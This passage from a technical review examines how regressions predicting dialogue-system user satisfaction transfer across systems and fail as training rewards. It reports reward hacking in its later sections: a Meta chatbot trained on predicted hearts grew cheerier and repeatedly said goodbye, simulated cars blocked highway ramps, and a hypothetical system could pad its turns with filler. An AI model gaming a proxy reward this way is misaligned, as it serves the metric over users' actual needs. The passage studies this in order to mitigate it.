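The formula also shows how much the spread would have to change to produce the AT&T results if users' responses and σe stayed the same. With several predictors, x stands for their weighted sum. For the ELVIS regression to go from 0.42 to 0.55 on TOOT, the spread on TOOT would have to be

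√[(0.55/0.45) / (0.42/0.58)] = 1.30

times as large as on ELVIS. For the drop to 0.36 on ANNIE, it would have to be 0.88 times as large. Differences of this size between systems are unremarkable. But to reduce R² from 0.47 for novices to 0.04 for experts, the experts' spread would have to be only 22% of the novices'. Experts probably had fewer disastrous calls, but that is a very large reduction.

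TOOT's results may have varied widely because its designers tested two versions. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* compares a version whose dialogue strategy users could change with one whose strategy was fixed, and users preferred the adaptable one. Mixing better and worse versions makes satisfaction easier to predict. A regression fitted to that experiment explained 55% of the variance in satisfaction, the same share that the ELVIS regression explained on TOOT. If the two figures come from similar dialogues, the ELVIS regression did about as well on TOOT as one fitted to TOOT itself.

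Sanders and Le report that word error rate alone explained 14% of the variance in users' reports of task completion in the first Communicator evaluation, in 2000, and 6.9% in the second, in 2001. A narrower range of error rates can't explain the drop. The standard deviation rose from 19.1 to 21.3 percentage points, which would have raised the variance explained to about 17% if each error had done as much harm as in 2000. A few very bad calls may account for the larger standard deviation, since the range of the middle half of calls narrowed slightly, from 23 to 21 points. But that narrowing is far too small to halve the variance explained, so the effect of errors must have weakened.

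### Speech recognition errors that hide other faults

The same formula shows how one severe fault can hide smaller ones. If x is the length of the system's prompts, recognition errors are among the "other influences". When the number of recognition errors varies widely, σe is large, and prompt length may fail a significance test and be left out of the model. It could still be an important predictor for a system that rarely misunderstands users. Users may also pay less attention to small faults when the system keeps misunderstanding them, as Engelbrecht and colleagues suggested.

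Hajdinjak and Mihelič cite an AT&T study from 1999 in which the significance of the predictors changed as the recogniser improved. The effect of better recognition may also depend on how good recognition already is. Satisfaction in the 2001 Communicator data hardly changed until more than 35% of words were wrong, BoRIS callers saw no benefit from accuracy above 80%, and the effect on INSPIRE users was much weaker above 73%. A straight line fitted to many calls with poor recognition will therefore exaggerate the benefit of going from good recognition to excellent. This may have contributed to the failure on ANNIE's experts, if most of their calls were in the range where accuracy made little difference.

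Recognition errors were probably not the main reason the equations were unstable. The weather service had a person listen to the callers, which removed these errors, yet its two equations had no predictor in common.

### Correlated measures and small samples

Regression has trouble dividing the credit between two measures that rise and fall together. For two standardised predictors with a correlation of r, the standard error of each weight is approximately

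√[(1 − R²) / ((n − 3)(1 − r²))]

where n is the number of dialogues. With 68 dialogues and an R² of 0.4, the standard error is 0.10 if the predictors are unrelated and 0.22 if their correlation is 0.9. In the second case, a true weight of 0.3 could easily come out as 0 or 0.6. Hajdinjak and Mihelič recommend dropping one of any two predictors whose correlation exceeds 0.7, which keeps the standard error for a pair to at most 1.4 times its value for unrelated predictors.

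This makes the weights more stable but harder to interpret. When Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues applied the rule to dialogues with Copilot, they kept the number of turns in which Copilot supplied information and dropped four measures that correlated with it at 0.85 to 0.98: total turns, follow-ups, expansions and recollections of earlier turns. The negative weight on the measure they kept could reflect any of the five.

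More data would make such weights more precise, but wouldn't help if the correlations between measures changed on a new system. In the weather service, a low share of replies with data correlated with "no data" replies when a person managed the dialogue, and with redirections when the program did. A regression that used one of these measures in place of another would therefore mispredict satisfaction when the dialogue manager changed.

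Two equations can use mostly different predictors and fit about equally well. In their 1997 comparison of two versions of ELVIS, Walker and colleagues explained 42% of the variance in user satisfaction with the number of user turns and recognition accuracy. Walker's later equation for ELVIS explained 39% with recognition accuracy, users' reports of task completion, interruptions and rejections. The equations share only recognition accuracy, partly because the earlier regression was limited to objective measures, which excluded users' reports of completion. A change of predictors between two studies is therefore weak evidence that either equation would fail on the other's data.

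Small samples also cause overfitting, which could explain the whole loss on new users of INSPIRE and BoRIS. By a standard approximation, the mean squared error on new data is (n + p)/(n − p) times the error on the training data, where p is the number of fitted weights, including the constant. For Walker's ELVIS equation, with 197 dialogues and five weights, the factor is only 1.05. In the experiments that Engelbrecht and Möller analysed, the rise in error was much larger:

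| System | Dialogues | Unexplained share, training | Unexplained share, new users | Ratio | Weights needed for this ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INSPIRE | 84 | 0.420 | 0.798 | 1.90 | 26 |
| BoRIS | 197 | 0.534 | 0.765 | 1.43 | 35 |

The final PARADISE equations may have been short, but choosing a few predictors from a very long list can cause overfitting, much as fitting many weights can. Fewer weights are enough to overfit when one person made several of the calls, because those calls provide less information than the same number from different people. An overfitted model could fail to carry over even if the new users had exactly the same priorities as the old ones.

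### Differences between raters

A regression that knows only what happened in the dialogue can't tell strict raters from generous ones, so its R² on new people can't exceed

variance due to the dialogue / total variance in the ratings

If differences between dialogues contribute a variance of 1 to satisfaction ratings, and differences in the raters' strictness and mood add another 1.5, even a perfect model of the dialogue can explain only 1/2.5 = 0.40 of the total variance.

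A study by Schmitt and Ultes, which *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* describes, gives an idea of how large this effect can be. People in a laboratory called the bus service Let's Go! and rated the dialogue after every turn. Experts later rated the same turns, and Schmitt and Ultes took the median of their ratings. They then trained models on the same automatically recorded measures to predict each kind of rating:

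| Information given to the model | Rank correlation with experts' ratings | Rank correlation with users' ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic measures | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Automatic measures and emotions | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Automatic measures, emotions and facts about the user, such as age and gender | 0.89 | 0.74 |

The users' ratings were much harder to predict than the experts', even though the dialogues were the same. Taking the median of the experts' ratings removed some of the disagreement between them, but the differences between users remained. Facts about the user improved predictions of the users' ratings more than predictions of the experts', which suggests that some of the differences between users are systematic. The experts' ratings may also have been easier to predict because the experts judged mainly by events the system had recorded.

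The Alexa models had a similar advantage, because they predicted annotators' ratings. Differences between raters limit the true fit for both the training data and new users, so they don't directly explain why R² is lower for new users. But they give a regression with too many predictors more random variation to fit.

Differences between whole groups of raters are a bigger problem for transfer. If the new users are stricter on average, the predictions will be too high on average. *Towards a tool for the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI)* (Hone and Graham, 2000) cites one experiment in which older people consistently rated speech recognition systems more favourably than younger people did, and another in which ratings depended on experience. Such a difference could have caused the large error in level between the two INSPIRE experiments, which had different participants.

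How strictly users rate a system may also be related to the predictors. Sanders and Le suggest that callers whom speech recognisers often misunderstand may also be hard for other people to understand, and so may be more tolerant of errors. A regression trained on such callers would underestimate how much recognition errors annoy everyone else.

An experiment's design can also affect how people use the scale. Callers in the 2000 Communicator evaluation could compare several systems, while those in 2001 knew only one. Walker and colleagues list this difference among the likely reasons for the lower fit that year.

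### Whether to add up the survey answers

PARADISE usually predicts the sum of a user's survey answers. Hone and Graham argue that the sum is meaningless unless all the questions measure the same thing. One caller might find a system accurate but slow, and another might find it fast but inaccurate, yet their totals could be equal. Hone and Graham say that earlier researchers, including the AT&T group, chose questions that seemed right without testing whether they measured the same thing. They also object to comparing single answers, since people interpret the same question differently. They propose asking several questions about each aspect of a system and checking that the answers agree.

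To find out what those aspects were, they wrote 50 statements and analysed 214 questionnaires from users of eight speech systems, including telephone banking and voice controls for cars. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, and found six groups:

| Group | What the statements concern | Consistency (Cronbach's alpha) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System response accuracy | Whether the system does what the user wants | 0.90 |
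| Likeability | Whether it is useful, pleasant and friendly | 0.91 |
| Cognitive demand | How much effort and tension it causes | 0.88 |
| Annoyance | Whether it is repetitive, boring or irritating | 0.77 |
| Habitability | Whether users know what to say and what the system is doing | 0.75 |
| Speed | Whether it responds quickly | 0.69 |

Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, is higher when the answers in a group agree more closely. Researchers generally want an alpha of at least 0.80 for a widely used questionnaire, and only the first three groups reach that level.

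The AT&T survey has one question about whether the system understood the user, one about knowing what to say and one about slow replies, so the total score depends on how many questions the designers happened to ask about each aspect. On a system with unpredictable delays, much of the variation in the total will come from the question about slow replies, while on a fast system it may come mostly from the question about understanding. The useful predictors will then differ, which could keep a model from carrying over even if users of both systems answer each question by the same standards.

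There is still a good case for a sum, because it reduces the random variation in single answers. If the answers to eight questions have an average correlation of 0.4, the share of variance that reflects what they have in common is 0.4 for one answer and

(8 × 0.4) / (1 + 7 × 0.4) = 0.84

for the total. A model that predicts only the common part could therefore have twice the R² on the total. The real gain may be smaller, as it was when Compagnoni predicted an average of several answers about BoRIS.

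Users' answers could also all reflect a general opinion of the system, even though they fall into six groups. Hone and Graham used Varimax rotation, a method that keeps the groups uncorrelated. It can therefore divide the answers into groups even when people who like a system tend to rate everything about it highly. Other data suggest that people do rate systems this way. In an earlier study that Hone and Graham cite, each of twelve ratings was highly correlated with overall acceptability. In the Communicator data, Sanders and Le found that willingness to use a system regularly and ease of getting information shared 54% of their variance. But some of this agreement may come from users marking everything down after a bad call, so a total score can be consistent without measuring each part of the system well.

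As a compromise, Hajdinjak and Mihelič proposed adding up only the answers about the part of the system under study. With all the data included, R² for their four-answer score was 0.39 when a person managed the dialogue and 0.34 when the program did. R² for the total of all eight answers fell from 0.44 to 0.18. Most of the decline therefore depended on which answers they added up. However, they chose the four answers partly because regressions could predict them, which favours the shorter score. The two equations for this score also had no predictor in common, so a better choice of questions didn't make the predictors stable.

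### What remains unexplained

Differences in sample size and in the number of candidate measures are probably the main reason the German regressions lost so much more accuracy on new users than the ELVIS regression lost on new dialogues. The German researchers also predicted a single rating, which is harder than predicting a total. These differences could explain the gap even if German users were as consistent as American ones and new users wanted the same things as earlier users. The same applies to the physics tutor, where each regression had data from fewer than 30 students.

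The failure to predict satisfaction among ANNIE's expert users is harder to explain. A narrower range in the experts' measures could account for all of it only if the range were extremely narrow. Overfitting is unlikely to be the main cause, because the AT&T group had more data than the German researchers. Experts may have had different priorities, or nearly all their calls may have been good enough that speech recognition no longer affected their satisfaction. Researchers would need the spread of the experts' measures and a regression fitted to the experts themselves to choose between these explanations.

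It is also not fully clear why models carried over to TOOT and ANNIE. Users may judge different systems in similar ways, or the result may depend on the platform, recogniser and survey that these systems shared with ELVIS. No test in the table applied a regression fitted on one laboratory's system to another laboratory's system for the same task.

The comparison of weather services is the best evidence that changing the system can change which measures matter, because "no data" replies had a strong effect in one version and a weak effect in the other. But the two versions also had different callers. Even more things changed between the two INSPIRE experiments and between the two Communicator evaluations. The music player test came closest to isolating one factor, but it predicted people's satisfaction partly from their own opinions of the output.

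Researchers could separate these causes by having novices and experienced users each try two systems for the same task, with the same survey and the same definitions of the measures. They could train a regression on novices using the first system, then test it on the other three combinations of users and system. Fitting a separate regression to each of the four combinations would show how much of any loss in accuracy came from the old weights and how much from satisfaction being harder to predict in the new group.

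## What the transfer results imply for using the regression as a reward

When a developer trains a dialogue system to maximise a performance function, the system's conversations start to differ from those used to fit the regression. Training on the function is therefore itself a transfer problem, even if the task, the users and the survey stay the same. It can be harder than predicting satisfaction with another company's system, because training favours the dialogues that the function scores highly, including those that it scores too highly. Walker saw it as an advantage of her method that a developer no longer needs satisfaction reports from users after fitting the function. But the function can replace those reports only if it also predicts satisfaction accurately for the dialogues that the new policy produces.

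### Predicted gains and residuals

The residual of a dialogue is the user's actual satisfaction minus the predicted satisfaction. Averaging over all dialogues under the old policy and all dialogues under the new one gives

True gain = predicted gain + change in average residual

This is true of any regression, good or bad. Training increases the predicted gain, but the true gain also depends on the change in the average residual, which the system can't observe during training. Because the average residual on the training data is zero, that change equals the average residual under the new policy.

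R² doesn't measure this change, because it describes only dialogues under the old policy. Large residuals may still average zero under the new policy, and small ones may all shift in the same direction. Two invented regressions, each with a single measure and everything in standard deviations, show the difference:

| | Regression A | Regression B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | Recognition accuracy | Words per system turn |
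| Reason for the correlation | Accuracy affects satisfaction | Both depend on how far the user got |
| Weight | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| R² | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Predicted gain if a policy raises the measure by 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| True gain | 0.30 | 0 |
| Change in average residual | 0 | −0.90 |

Regression A is a sound reward, even though it is nearly useless for predicting a single user's score. Regression B predicts single scores very well, but a system trained on it could increase its reward by adding filler words to every turn.

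The music player's published averages allow a rough calculation with real ratings. Compared with the imitation policy, the learned policy shortened dialogues by 0.79 turns and raised users' average opinion of the screen output by 0.75 points. If the weights are standardised, the regression that Rieser and Lemon fitted to the imitation policy predicts that task ease rises by 0.55 points. It actually rose by 0.73, so the average residual rose by 0.18. However, only 0.15 points of the predicted rise come from the shorter dialogues, and the rest comes from questionnaire answers.

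The original Wizard-of-Oz weights were much further off. With the spreads from the user test, they predict a gain of about 0.09 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the actual gain of 0.40. ELVIS's function also predicted too small a gain. Both errors were in the users' favour, but the method does not guarantee this.

A high R² does limit the possible damage if the new policy only changes how often each kind of dialogue occurs. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower limit on the true gain. If we treat a whole dialogue as one step of their decision process, it is

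True gain / σ_S ≥ (1/r) · [predicted gain / σ_P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Here r is the correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction under the old policy, so r² is R² for a least-squares regression. σ_S and σ_P are the standard deviations of actual and predicted satisfaction. χ² measures how much the mix of dialogues has changed. It equals the ratio of each kind of dialogue's new frequency to its old one, averaged over the new policy's dialogues, minus 1.

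ELVIS's strategies for initiative, reading and summarising had 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible combinations. If ELVIS chose each strategy with equal probability and every dialogue involved all three choices, one dialogue in 18 would follow any particular combination. Always using that combination would make such dialogues 18 times as common, so χ² is 17. With an R² of 0.39, the average predicted score would have to rise by √(0.61 × 17) = 3.2 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. Even with an R² of 0.90, it would have to rise by 1.3. The theorem allows for the worst possible pattern of residuals, so real results should usually be better, but R² alone can't show that a reward is safe. If the new policy produces dialogues that never occurred under the old one, the theorem guarantees nothing.

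### The same change scored with two equations

The two Communicator equations can disagree about whether a change is an improvement at all. Suppose that a developer makes a travel system confirm more of what it hears. Task completion rises by 0.5 standard deviations, duration also rises by 0.5, and the other measures stay the same. The change in predicted satisfaction is

2000 equation: 0.43 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 0.5 = +0.14

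2001 equation: 0.32 × 0.5 − 0.44 × 0.5 = −0.06

A system trained on the 2000 equation would learn to confirm more, while one trained on the 2001 equation would learn not to. Under the 2000 equation, a change raises the reward if completion rises by more than 0.35 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra duration. Under the 2001 equation, completion must rise by more than 1.38. Any change with a ratio between these two would raise the reward under the 2000 equation and lower it under the 2001 equation, so conflicts like this one aren't rare.

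Part of the disagreement may come from the units. The organisers redefined task completion between the two years, so half a standard deviation may not represent the same improvement in both. Durations probably also varied more in 2001, when the trips differed more in complexity. Suppose the extra confirmations take one minute, and the standard deviation of duration was two minutes in 2000 and four in 2001. The extra minute is then 0.5 standard deviations in 2000 but 0.25 in 2001, and the 2001 score becomes 0.16 − 0.11 = +0.05. A developer should therefore convert the weights of two rewards into survey points per minute or per completed task before comparing them.

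Holding everything else fixed is also unrealistic. Confirmation questions are short, so more of them would probably lower the average number of words per system turn. With the original units, a drop of 0.2 standard deviations in that average would reduce the 2001 score by another 0.08.

Each equation could be right for its own year. Walker and colleagues suggested that duration became more important because users were completing more tasks. Rieser and Lemon likewise thought that dialogue length and presentation matter more once users complete their tasks. If so, when a policy raises completion, the weights in its reward become out of date.

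### Correlation and effect

The regression does not establish causes, although Walker calls the structure behind PARADISE a "causal model". The weights describe how satisfaction differed between dialogues that happened to differ in some measure, and satisfaction may not change in the same way when a new policy changes that measure.

The 2001 Communicator equation gives words per system turn a larger weight than task completion, so a system could gain more by padding its turns than by helping users complete their tasks. If padding raised words per turn by one standard deviation and call length by half a standard deviation, predicted satisfaction would still rise by 0.41 − 0.22 = 0.19.

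Medical researchers have a similar problem when they use a surrogate, an early measure such as the amount of virus in the blood, to predict whether a treatment will prolong life. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, explain that the usual method makes two assumptions. For dialogues, these are that nothing unmeasured influences both the interaction parameters and satisfaction, and that the policy affects satisfaction only through those parameters.

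Patience could violate the first assumption. Suppose that half the callers are patient, and that they complete 95% of their tasks while the others complete 75%. Suppose also that patient callers give scores 3 points higher whether or not they succeed, and that completing a task itself adds 2 points. Patient callers make up 56% of those who succeed but only 17% of those who fail, so the average difference between success and failure is 2 + 3 × (0.56 − 0.17), or about 3.2 points. A regression on completion alone would overstate the benefit of raising completion by more than half. A change of voice that users enjoy violates the second assumption if it leaves all the measures unchanged, as happened with the two human speakers on BoRIS.

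Such errors can reverse the direction of the gain, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. According to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), this can happen even when the surrogate has a positive average effect on the outcome. Suppose each extra minute lowers satisfaction by 0.2 points for novices and 1 point for experts, and the two groups are the same size. A regression on the pooled data would give a weight of about −0.6 per minute. A policy with longer help messages shortens novices' calls by two minutes by preventing errors, but lengthens experts' calls by one. The average call becomes half a minute shorter, so the regression predicts a gain of 0.3 points. Novices actually gain 0.4 points and experts lose 1, for an average loss of 0.3. The failure to predict the satisfaction of ANNIE's experts makes this possibility hard to dismiss.

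Bibaut and colleagues propose learning the weights from many past randomised experiments. They look for a function whose average residual is zero in every experiment, not just over all the data, whereas ordinary regression minimises the spread of the residuals. ELVIS chose its strategies at random, so Walker's data suit this method, but 219 dialogues give only about 12 for each of the 18 combinations of strategies. Averages of so few dialogues are noisy, and Bibaut and colleagues developed their method partly because small experiments can bias the weights.

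### A learned reward tested on Meta's chatbot

Meta has tested a learned satisfaction reward on a much larger scale. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply, which happened about once in a thousand replies. Unlike a PARADISE model, the network takes the conversation itself as input and predicts hearts instead of survey scores. But the team checked the network's predictions on new versions of the chatbot, both before and after using them as a reward.

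The first check used ten versions that the team had not trained to earn hearts. For each one, the team averaged the network's predictions over replies to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. The correlations for PARADISE regressions were all much lower, but they were for single dialogues, not averages.

The team then trained the chatbot on a combination of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to one of three versions:

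| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave more hearts, so the reward carried over to the new policies in that sense. With a million prompts per version, the smaller increase is about 97 hearts on top of 1,000, or 9.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%.

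The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye again and again. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, since users often gave one at the end of a conversation. The network had learned a real correlation, but ending a conversation early doesn't make it a good one. Goodbyes can explain little of the 28% increase in hearts, though, because an extra 2.1% of replies with twice the usual chance of a heart would raise the rate by only about 2%. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone.

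More hearts don't necessarily mean more satisfied users, and the loss of helpfulness suggests that they sometimes didn't. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, but this is also only a correlation, and people who already like the chatbot may do both. The team's results suggest that testing only on ordinary new systems is not enough. The correlation of 0.95 gave no sign of the goodbyes, which became a problem only when training rewarded them.

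### When a rough reward can be good enough

A reward only has to rank policies correctly, not predict each user's rating, because learning depends on averages over many dialogues. Engelbrecht and colleagues list both rewards and the monitoring of deployed systems among the uses of satisfaction models, but only finding individual bad calls requires good predictions for single dialogues. The accurate averages for BoRIS and INSPIRE are therefore more relevant here than the low R² on new users, although those averages came from conditions already in the training data.

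The number of ways the system can exploit mistakes in the reward also matters. Walker wrote ELVIS's strategies by hand, and each was a sensible way of reading email, so the system could not invent filler or hang up early. The music player's learned policy was a table of 371 combinations of situation and action. A chatbot that can write any reply has far more room to find one that the reward overvalues.

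Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study the case without such limits. They call a reward unhackable if increasing it can never reduce what the designer wants. When a system can follow any policy, including random mixtures, practically no imperfect reward meets this condition. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a traffic simulator. Average speed is a good sign of short journeys when people drive normally, but a system trained to maximise it made its cars block the ramps onto the highway, so highway traffic moved freely while the drivers behind those cars were stuck.

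Developers also have to compare a regression with the rewards they would otherwise use. In *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Paek (2006) describes the usual practice as a small penalty for each turn and a large reward or penalty at the end, with values that almost always come from intuition. He also warns that a system's behaviour is very sensitive to these values. A regression with uncertain weights at least uses some evidence about what users like.

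These arguments are strongest for a system like ELVIS or the music player, which has a few reasonable options and an obvious fault to correct. Real users rated the timing of the music player's results at 5.36 out of 7 with the learned policy and 4.42 with the imitation policy, so training fixed the problem that Rieser and Lemon set out to solve. Performance on the driving task, which the reward left out, did not differ significantly between the two policies.

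### Checking the reward

Before any training, a developer can calculate the average residual for each strategy in the existing data. If users of one strategy are consistently more satisfied than the function predicts, the reward undervalues that strategy. The developer can also refit the function without the dialogues from one strategy or system version, then predict the average satisfaction for those dialogues. This is closer to what training requires than leaving out random dialogues, but it can miss faults that appear only under optimisation, as Meta's chatbot shows.

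Simulated users can't replace new ratings. If the simulation scores each dialogue with the performance function, predicted and "actual" satisfaction are the same by construction. Paek points out that a high reward in simulation doesn't guarantee that real people will agree, and recommends user studies as well.

The most direct check is to assign new users at random to the old or the new policy, survey both groups, and compare their average residuals, using the original weights, means and standard deviations for both. If residuals have a standard deviation of 5 survey points, estimating the change to within 1 point with 95% confidence takes about 190 people per policy. With 18 per policy, the margin is more than 3 points. The same survey shows directly which policy users prefer, so the residuals are mainly useful for deciding whether to trust the function in another round of training.

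Refitting the function to the new ratings shows whether the relative weights have changed, and so whether the next policy should be different. But after a separate refit, the change in the average residual is no longer visible, because the new constant brings the average back to zero. To avoid this, the developer can fit one regression to both sets of ratings and add a variable that is 1 for the new policy and 0 for the old. The weight on this variable estimates how much satisfaction changed for reasons that the other measures don't capture.

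The survey itself may miss something important, as happened when programmers were happy with Copilot's wrong answers. Developers should therefore check task success separately, using evidence other than the user's opinion. They could also make task success a requirement instead of one term in a sum, and reject any policy that completes fewer tasks, however high its predicted satisfaction. Han and colleagues similarly suggest optimizing their chatbot for hearts only while its helpfulness score stays high.

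For systems with more freedom, Laidlaw and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the old policy's behaviour. In their language-model experiment, a larger reward model supplied the "true" score. Training on a smaller reward model's score without a penalty lowered the true score from 16.4 to 9.2, while training with a χ² penalty raised it to 16.9. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead trains for the worst case among all rewards with a given correlation, and got better worst-case results than Laidlaw's method. Both approaches need an estimate of the correlation between the reward and what users want, so a developer would still have to survey some users.
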